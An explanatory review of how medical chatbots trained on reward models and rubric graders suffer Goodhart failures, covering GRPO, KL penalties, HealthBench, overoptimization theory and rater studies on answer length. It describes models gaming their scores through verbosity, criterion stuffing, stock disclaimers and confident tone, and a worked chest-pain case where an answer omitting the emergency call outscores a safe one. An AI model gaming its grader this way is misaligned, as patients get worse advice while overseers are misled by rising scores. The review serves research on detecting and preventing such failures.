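# Goodhart failures in medical language models trained on rater and grader scores

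## How medical chatbots are trained on scores, and how a score can mislead

A medical chatbot is a large language model that people consult about symptoms, test results and treatments. It is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write replies. Some are general assistants, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask it health questions each week. Others are built for medicine, such as the Alibaba model described in *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a model with millions of users.

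Developers train medical chatbots first on a huge collection of documents and then on example answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is a stand-in for good advice, which is what the developer wants. With enough training to raise the score, the score can go up while the advice stays the same or gets worse. Researchers call this a Goodhart failure, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

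### Why advice to a patient has no answer key

Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the result, such as by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or by running code against tests. A program can also grade a multiple-choice medical exam from its answer key, but there is no key for answering a parent's message about a feverish baby. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reply to an open medical question may be partly correct, incomplete, or wrong in a way that matters clinically, and *Beyond MedQA* (2025) notes that several replies may all be acceptable.

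What happens to the patient is a poor measure of a chatbot's reply. Most feverish children recover whatever the chatbot wrote, so even a bad reply is usually followed by a good outcome. The outcome also comes days or months later, and it depends on the patient's age, other illnesses and willingness to follow the advice. Often nobody records it. Physicians have the same trouble judging their own work. According to the review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a physician often never learns how a patient fared, and some errors never come to light.

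*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to measure a chatbot's effect on patients' health. The field experiment randomised access to a chatbot before more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. Its only measure of short-term health was whether patients returned to the same hospital within two weeks. Patients with access did so 1.2 percentage points less often, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance, and the researchers warn that it may reflect how people seek care rather than how well they were. After a month, the experiment had produced one weak signal about the chatbot as a whole, whereas reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer. Each training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which used small models, took 300 steps with 64 questions per step and eight answers per question, or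 about 154,000 scores.

### Three scores that stand in for the outcome

The most direct substitute is a physician's opinion. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), fifteen physicians marked each chatbot reply for defects, such as a missing critical fact, without knowing which chatbot had written it. They also counted it as a defect if an overlong reply put a crucial point at the very end, where the patient would probably miss it. Physicians can instead compare two replies and pick the better one. OpenAI uses both methods on a large scale. It reports a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and a separate panel that compared models' replies with physicians' replies. Even at this scale, physician review is too slow to supply a training run directly. OpenAI mentions a new physician review every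 few minutes, and at that pace 154,000 verdicts would take roughly a year.

Developers therefore fit a second network, the *reward model*, to the human judgments. *PrivMedChat* (2026) describes the usual method. The network trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to the other. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, and it rises for the higher-scoring answer as the gap widens. The fitted network can score any answer quickly, but it can also learn to reward other features that distinguished the preferred answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the surface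 features to which such models tend to overfit.

An alternative to a reward model is a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for one question. Another language model, the *grader*, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Physicians can write the rubrics, but Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write them from reference answers for their main training set of about 20,000 medical prompts. Each rubric had 7 to 20 items, with "essential" items weighted 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. Rubrics are appealing because anyone can see where the points came from, whereas a reward model gives only a single number.

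### One training step with a rubric reward

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example that is small enough to work through. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after factor replacement and that the blood pressure is dropping. They list four criteria:

- tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences (+10)
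- fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- mentions fluid resuscitation (+7)
- gives specific dosing for factor replacement (+8)

Three of these are *presence criteria*, which an answer meets by containing something. The one with negative points works as an *absence criterion* because it describes a fault to avoid.

A step begins with the model writing several answers to the same question. The grader checks every criterion against every answer, and a formula turns the verdicts into one number, the *additive reward*:

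$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion's statement is true of the answer and 0 if not. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights alone, here 25 points. Clipping turns any negative result into 0.

The algorithm then compares the answers with one another. The usual choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

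$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

An answer with a positive advantage $A_j$ becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Four invented answers to the haemophilia question, with an average reward of 0.42, would come out like this:

| Answer | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with the call for help, then mentions fluids | 10 + 7 | 0.68 | +0.99 |
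| Gives fluids and exact dosing, with the call for help in the last paragraph | 7 + 8 | 0.60 | +0.68 |
| Opens with the call for help and stops | 10 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Mentions fluids, never mentions calling for help | 7 − 10 | 0 | −1.60 |

The step makes the answer with the late call for help more likely, and the answer that opens with the call and stops slightly less likely. This is not yet a failure, because a clinician at the bedside might well want the dosing. But an answer can earn the other points without an early call for help. Details of the formula vary between papers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the total of all weights, ignoring their signs. That version ranks the four answers in this example in the same order.

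GRPO compares answers only with one another, so training still reinforces the best of several poor answers. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a useless paragraph in a winning answer as much as the sentence that earned the points.

Many developers add a brake, the *KL penalty*. It subtracts from the training objective an amount that grows with the distance between the current model's output distribution and that of a reference model, typically the *base model*, meaning the model as it was before this training:

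$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. *PrivMedChat* calls this penalty critical in medical settings because it is meant to stop the model from exploiting the reward. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used no KL penalty by default. The penalty depends only on how far the model has moved from the reference model, so it slows useful changes as well as harmful ones.

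### HealthBench

Much of the evidence on rubric training in medicine relies on one benchmark, HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user's message that the model under test must answer. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had described. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 unique criteria. The average conversation has about eleven criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and the scoring rule is the additive reward given above. An answer's *coverage* is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

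The five categories of criteria are accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, and instruction following. The conversations cover seven themes, including emergency referrals, responding under uncertainty, and response depth, meaning whether an answer is too thin or too wordy for the question.

OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 grades the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that when OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grades with doctors' grades, they agreed about as closely as doctors did with each other. This is reassuring for ordinary answers, but it is weaker evidence that the grades are reliable for a model trained over thousands of attempts to produce answers that a grader accepts.

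Two subsets of HealthBench come up often. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses just 34 predefined criteria. Several physicians validated these criteria, which cover critical behaviour such as sending an emergency to hospital. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of the time scored below 32%. Small models do so badly on HealthBench Hard that clipping scores at 0 hides the differences between them. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports an official score of 0 for almost every training method tested on models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

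### When the reward is also the examination

Researchers often use the same kind of rubric as a training reward and as a test. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* split HealthBench into 2,000 conversations for training, 500 for validation and 2,500 for testing, and used GPT-4.1 both to supply the reward and to grade the test. The paper describes this as the fairer choice, because a different grader would have disadvantaged the method trained directly on the reward.

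Separate test questions protect against memorised answers, but not against a habit that earns points on nearly any rubric, such as naming every drug and test that could be relevant. If a grader accepts a bare mention of side effects as "discusses side effects" in training, it will do the same in the test. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, raised a small model's score on HealthBench Hard from 7.0 to 27.5 with only 2,000 training samples and rubrics generated for each case. The model very likely became much better at advising patients and also learned what answers to rubric questions look like, but the score alone does not show how much each contributed. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a reward built from a rubric is still a proxy, however readable its parts.

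### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this remark when explaining how optimization amplifies small gaps between a goal and its measure. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. For a patient, the weak form might be a longer answer that gives the same advice, and the strong form might be an answer so long that the patient never reaches the advice.

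*Overoptimization* is training against a stand-in score past the point where a higher score goes with better answers. Before that point, score and quality often rise together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

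Other problems, such as noisy scores and missing medical knowledge, can look like overoptimization. A noisy score errs at random, so averaging repeated gradings removes much of the error. Overoptimization exploits errors that recur whenever an answer has a certain feature, so grading the answer again with the same grader repeats the mistake. A model may also give bad advice because it lacks the medical knowledge, in which case the base model fails on the same question. Using a measure that was not part of the reward to compare the model before and after training helps distinguish overoptimization from these problems.

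Length needs particular care because some requests, such as one for a visit note with a diet and exercise plan, deserve a long answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a longer answer may contain more useful content but also has more chances to satisfy positive criteria, so OpenAI now publishes length-adjusted scores.

### Four symptoms

*Verbosity* is more length than the question requires. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a model trained on an additive reward that answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters, or several pages. The reply failed both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in verbose text.

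*Criterion stuffing* means adding short mentions of many likely checklist items to collect credit, whether or not they help the patient. It usually makes an answer longer, but a short answer can also be stuffed, for example by listing ten possible diagnoses without indicating which one fits.

Warnings are harder to judge because many are appropriate. A *stock disclaimer* appears regardless of the case, such as advice to consult a professional at the end of a reply about a paper cut. In the hospital experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot attached a caution to 69.7% of its general mentions of medication. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time called for disclaimers on medical matters, so the high rate could result from deliberate policy rather than a flawed score, and it does not establish overoptimization.

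The last symptom is *confident tone*, wording that is surer than the evidence allows. Physicians who review answers for OpenAI look for it, and HealthBench has a theme for it. A rater who cannot check a claim may mistake confidence for competence, and a reward model trained on those ratings would reproduce the preference. Too much hedging can also mislead. For crushing chest pain, a firm "go to the emergency department now" is better advice than a hedged version.

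## Theory: why pushing a score harder can lower the quality of advice

A longer answer or a more confident tone can raise a score without helping the patient. This explains why training on the score might fail to improve the advice, but not why it would make the advice worse. Whether the advice stops improving or gets worse depends on the kind of error in the score.

### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimizing a measure breaks its link with the goal. Its examples concern wind speeds and school tests, so the medical examples here are invented.

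*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If a score is true quality plus random error, the top-scoring answers are partly good and partly lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton work out the consequence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When quality $G$ and error $X$ are independent, follow normal distributions, and the error averages zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $m$ is

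$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \mu + (m-\mu)\,\frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G)+\text{Var}(X)}$$

where $M = G + X$ is the score and $\mu$ is the average quality. If a grader's errors vary as much as quality does, an answer that scores two points above average is typically only one point better than average. The developer gets less than the score promised, but a higher score still means a better answer. Noise of this kind cannot cause a decline by itself.

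*Extremal* failure happens when training pushes replies outside the range in which anyone checked the score. A reward model that learned to favour length from physicians' choices among replies of 100 to 400 words may also favour a reply of 2,000 words, a length no physician judged. The rule it learned is too simple and comes from too narrow a range. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a case where the rule is right within the observed range, but the relationship between the feature and quality changes outside it. For example, naming three danger signs helps a parent watch a feverish baby, but a parent given thirty no longer knows which ones matter.

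In *causal* failure, the score and the quality are correlated only because something else causes both. Physicians who know a condition well tend to cite the guideline for it, so replies with citations are usually better. Training a model to cite guidelines produces more citations but doesn't teach it what those physicians know.

*Adversarial* failure requires another party with its own aims. For example, vendors might learn that a hospital picks chatbots by their published benchmark scores, and train for the benchmark. A model could also be the adversary if it could work out what its grader accepts and write answers that exploit it. Gao and colleagues judged their 2022 models too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

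### A curve that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues wanted to track true quality while a model trained against a proxy, but this would have required far too many human judgments. In place of human raters, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores throughout.

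They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured how far the resulting output distribution had moved from the initial model's, using the KL divergence, the same quantity that a KL penalty charges for. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

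$$\text{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as the distance, these curves fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

$R$ is measured in standard deviations of gold scores, with the initial model's average gold score set to 0. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how fast that gain erodes with distance. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Logarithms are natural, so KL is measured in nats.

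To see what the best-of-n formula implies, take the invented values $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.25$:

| Answers to choose from | KL (nats) | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}} = 2$. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from eight, although the chosen answer has a higher proxy score. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$ and falls more slowly afterwards. With $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.5$, also invented, it peaks at about 7 nats, and the whole gain is gone at about 55.

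Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then accurately predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one left the peak at nearly the same distance, so in this setting a more capable model did not overoptimize sooner. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, since noise alone would have left the gold score rising.

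One of their sample questions is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of a hundred was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher and the gold model much lower. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. Single questions are noisier than averages, but this one also shows that the gold model can be wrong. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment measures the gap between two reward models, not the gap between a reward model and what people need.

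### How many comparisons, and which answers they tell apart

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, response qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

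$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given question. The reasoning behind the second term is short. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the data cannot single out anything better than the best of those. The best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. Once $K$ passes $\log(1+2pM)$, letting the model move further cannot raise this ceiling.

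This is discouraging for medicine, because physicians' comparisons are expensive. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise it by about 12%, and the sensible KL budget would grow by only 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, and slightly better in some runs with noisy labels, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They reweighted or selected existing answers rather than training a language model, and left tests with human preferences to future work.

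Quality falls, rather than just levelling off, only if the score is wrong about the answers it rates highest, according to *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from a known result: training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ ideally multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The exponential concentrates the trained model's answers at the top of the scale. If the base model's proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, about 86% of the trained model's answers come from the highest-scoring tenth.

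Their theorem lets one compute the average true quality for any pattern of misranking. Suppose true quality is also spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that the base model averages 0.50. One proxy ranks every answer correctly, another ranks the worse half in reverse order, and another ranks the better half in reverse order:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | All correct | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
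|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weak optimization) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 (strong optimization) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Errors in scoring poor answers hardly matter because the trained model rarely gives them, but errors in scoring good answers produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues saw. The three proxies are nearly indistinguishable at weak optimization, so a short trial run would not reveal which one a developer has.

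Rubrics seem to have this weakness. *Chasing the Tail* compared rubric scores with the verdicts of GPT-4.1, which had also written the rubrics. The initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66.2% of answer pairs from a weak model, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Many good answers tied because they met the same criteria, and ties counted as errors, so the lower figure does not mean that the rubrics did worse than a coin toss. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of excellent answers and add criteria to tell them apart. In one medical case, it added the criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Agreement on the stronger model's pairs rose to between 46% and 49%, but the rubrics still failed to separate many of them.

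### When a KL penalty helps

Penalising distance from the base model may help if the trouble lies far from it. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had no benefit beyond that of stopping training earlier. Runs with different penalties had the same gold score at the same distance from the initial model, though the researchers caution that this could depend on training settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), by contrast, reports that training against an ordinary proxy went much better with the penalty than without it. The two results are compatible because stopping early helps a lot when an unpenalised run would go far past the peak in gold score, although the penalty does not identify where that peak is.

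Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more exact conditions, which depend on how often extreme errors occur. They treat the proxy reward as true quality plus error. An error is *light-tailed* if large values become rare at least exponentially fast, and *heavy-tailed* if they do not. When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, gradually loosening the penalty leads to ever better answers, provided that quality has no upper limit.

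If the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, the KL penalty can fail completely. Suppose the base model produces a certain garbled reply once in a million answers, and the reward model scores it at 10,000, while ordinary replies score around 0. If training raises the garbled reply's frequency to one in a thousand, the average reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats because the other 999 replies have not changed. Patients get the same advice as before, apart from an occasional garbled reply. With a heavy enough tail, the reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. In a setting without the KL penalty, El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly conclude that long-tailed discrepancies between measure and goal favour the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimization does harm.

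One fix is to penalize the model more heavily for making rare outputs common. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with the Rényi divergence and prove that this keeps the reward inflation finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed errors. In the example of the garbled reply, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 0.69 nats, more than a hundred times the KL divergence.

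Medical chatbots probably don't face this catastrophe. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions consistent with light tails. They also note that a bounded reward rules the catastrophe out. A rubric reward is bounded between 0 and 1, so no single extreme answer can dominate the average.

The other condition, that errors are independent of quality, is harder to meet. Kwa and colleagues give a small counterexample in which a grader scores very good and very bad answers exactly but sometimes scores middling ones far too high and sometimes far too low. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the very highest scores go to middling answers that the grader overrated, so strict enough selection returns the average quality to its level before selection. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this sort explains the decline that Gao and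 colleagues measured, although they cannot rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models.

A KL penalty therefore helps when the errors in the score are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, or when training would otherwise continue past the point where quality peaks. It does not prevent the model from learning a habit that raises the score while keeping it fairly close to the base model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that in its medical runs, a stronger penalty restored answer quality only once the model had stopped learning.

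### What an additive reward pays for

The theory so far applies to scores of any kind. For rubrics, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adds an argument about prices. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion $i$. If all weights are positive, the expected additive reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising $p_i$ by 0.1 increases the expected reward by 0.1 times that criterion's share of the total weight, however hard the improvement was. A small model may lack the clinical reasoning needed to recognise an emergency, but it can easily learn to add a reminder to drink enough water because it has read thousands of them. When the two criteria carry similar weights, a model trained to maximise expected reward learns to add the reminder first.

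Even a heavy weight may not protect the most important criterion in a rubric. Suppose a user reports twenty minutes of crushing chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call emergency services now. Seven easy criteria are worth 3 points each, such as mentioning heartburn as a possible cause, naming the ECG as a test, or suggesting a note of when the pain began. An answer that meets only those seven still scores 21 of 31 points.

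Answer A tells the user to call emergency services and meets two of the easy criteria. It earns 16 of 31 points, a reward of 0.52. Answer B never mentions emergency services but meets all seven easy criteria, so it earns 21 points, a reward of 0.68. If these two were the whole group in a GRPO step, A would have an advantage of −1 and B of +1, and the step would make B, the dangerous answer, more likely. The critical criterion would have to be worth more than 15 points for A to score higher than B, and more than 21 to outweigh all the easy criteria together. Each additional easy criterion raises that second threshold by 3.

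*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) identifies the same flaw, that meeting extra criteria can offset failing an essential one. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how this flaw develops during training, as models soon satisfy easy criteria such as fluency and format while subtler ones stay unmet for much longer.

GRPO makes the imbalance worse at the start because it learns only from differences between answers in the same group. If the model meets a hard criterion 2% of the time, only about 15% of groups of eight contain an answer that meets it. In the other 85%, the criterion has no effect on the step. A criterion that the model meets half the time produces a difference in 99% of groups. Later, when every answer meets the easy criteria, those no longer produce differences either. Only the hard criteria can then drive learning, and if the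 model still almost never meets them, learning stalls while the answers still lack the important part.

A good objection to the trade-off argument is that the additive reward still gives the best answer the highest score. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance and also meets the seven easy criteria earns the full 31 points. Telling someone to call takes one sentence, so a capable model does not need to choose between the critical criterion and the easy ones. The argument is strongest when the critical criterion requires judgment, such as deciding which chest pains are emergencies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents it as an argument about the objective, not as a proof of what training will produce.

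The argument also explains why training might fail to improve triage better than it explains why triage might get worse. A model that learns nothing about triage in training stays as good at it as the base model. For the advice to get worse, the material that earns easy points has to interfere with the important advice, for instance by pushing the call for help below several paragraphs about heartburn. An additive reward permits this whenever no criterion penalises it. Experiments have to test whether models behave this way, including experiments that hold the criteria fixed and change only how the reward combines them.

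### How far medical training goes along the curve

Developers cannot use these results to determine whether a medical model has reached the falling part of the curve. The formulas give the curve's shape, but Gao and colleagues estimated the coefficients for GPT-3 models and one particular gold model. Developers cannot apply those coefficients to a reward model trained on physicians' ratings, and even less to a rubric and a grader. Watching the training reward does not help either, because it keeps rising after the quality of advice has peaked.

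*Chasing the Tail* provides the most relevant evidence. In its longer runs, a model of 8 billion parameters trained on medical questions with the initial, unrefined rubrics. Its win rate against a stronger model and its HealthBench score both peaked early and then dropped quickly. With the refined rubrics, the decline came much later. So further training can make a small medical model worse, at least as measured by a model judge and a benchmark. Those measures are also proxies, so the advice could start to get worse for patients before either score fell, or could still be improving for them afterwards.

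Commercial developers can also postpone the peak by collecting new ratings as the model changes and fitting a new reward model to them, a step these runs did not include. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. With the invented values used earlier and four rounds, the score at the old peak would rise from 1.4 to 3.2. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same across rounds, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

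## Rating studies: what physicians and patients reward when they judge answers

A reward model can learn consistent errors from the people whose ratings it is trained on. This would happen if physicians or patients rated longer or warmer replies higher even when the medical content was the same.

Many researchers have collected human ratings of chatbots' medical replies, mostly to find out whether chatbots can match physicians. They often recorded how long the replies were, though they seldom set out to test for bias.

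### Longer replies and more satisfied readers

In the best-known comparison, from 2023, Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where physicians answer the public and had clinicians compare the physicians' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing who had written which. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) review this study and nine others in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. They report that the clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations, and that ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians'.

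*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used messages that patients had sent to their own clinics. Six clinicians graded AI replies to 59 messages, and 30 laypeople then rated their satisfaction with the best-graded system's replies and with the replies clinicians had sent. The AI replies scored 3.96 out of 5 and the clinicians' replies 3.05. The AI replies averaged 1,471 characters, while the clinicians' averaged 254, or two to three sentences.

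Among the clinicians' replies, an extra standard deviation of length (about 200 characters) was associated with 0.23 standard deviations more reader satisfaction. Among the AI replies, the figure was 0.10 and not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues suggest that extreme brevity lowers satisfaction, so extra words might help only until a reply stops seeming curt. The difference between the two figures is weak evidence for this, because the published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07 for each, and a gap of 0.13 could easily be chance. The two sets of replies also barely overlapped in length, so the study doesn't show how these readers would have rated a short AI reply or a long clinician reply.

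Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, asked patients directly about length. GPT-4o and two specialists in weight-loss surgery answered 200 real questions, and 189 patients rated the answers. On a scale where 1 meant far too short, 3 about right and 5 far too long, patients found GPT-4o's answers slightly long, at an average of 3.4, and the specialists' slightly short, at 2.4. For completeness they gave GPT-4o 4.5 out of 5 and the specialists 3.4. Another specialist, who did not know the source of each answer, found the two sets similar in accuracy and completeness. The patients may have needed explanations that a specialist takes for granted, or they may have mistaken length for completeness, and the ratings are consistent with both explanations.

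Specialists can also prefer the longer reply. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had six senior British diabetes clinicians answer patients' questions about glucose readings. The clinicians then rated one another's answers and those of a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. The chatbot's answers were nearly three times as long and scored 0.78 points higher on a five-point scale. The researchers hid the authorship, but the raters guessed it correctly in 81% of ratings.

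One study compared answers of nearly equal length, apparently without meaning to. In *DiaGuide-LLM*, Skjervold, Sævig and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o to keep its answers "short and concise" and compared them with answers that health professionals had written for diabetes associations' websites. GPT-4o's answers averaged 122 words and the professionals' averaged 115. The 273 raters, most of whom had diabetes, still gave GPT-4o slightly higher marks for knowledge, helpfulness and empathy. Longer GPT-4o answers did not get higher marks for knowledge.

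| Study | Raters | AI reply | Human reply | Advantage of the AI reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Clinicians | 211 words | 52 words | Preferred in 78.6% of evaluations |
| Kim and colleagues | 30 laypeople | 1,471 characters | 254 characters | 0.91 points for satisfaction |
| Vedder and colleagues | 189 patients | 607 characters | 262 characters | 1.1 points for completeness |
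| Guo and colleagues | 6 specialists | 211 words | 73 words | 0.78 points overall |
| Skjervold and colleagues | 273 patients and others | 122 words | 115 words | At most 0.36 points in any education group |

The advantage is smallest where the lengths match. A preference for length would produce this pattern, but the human answers also differed in other ways. A professional writing for a public website probably takes more care than a clinician working through inbox messages.

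### How the effect changes with length

*Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* (Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the steepest relation between length and ratings. Five AI systems answered 26 questions drawn from a German guideline on hip replacement. Three orthopaedic surgeons, who did not know which system had written what, agreed on accuracy and comprehensiveness scores for each of the 130 answers. Among answers to the same question, each doubling of the word count multiplied the odds of a higher accuracy rating by 16.2 and of a higher comprehensiveness rating by 33.5. At that rate, an answer with a 50% chance of reaching a given accuracy score would have a 94% chance at twice the length. Part of this arose because the better systems wrote more, and adjusting for the system reduced the figures to 10.3 and 26.9.

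These answers were very short, with the systems averaging 32 to 78 words and the guideline's own recommendations averaging 28. Doubling the length of a 32-word answer will usually add some medical content. The accuracy scale also favoured fuller answers, because only answers that needed no clarification could get the top mark, so a correct but terse answer could lose marks. Alalman and colleagues warn that the surgeons may have judged longer answers more comprehensive simply because they looked comprehensive. They also note that GPT-4 earned about the same accuracy ratings as GPT-4o with 20% fewer words.

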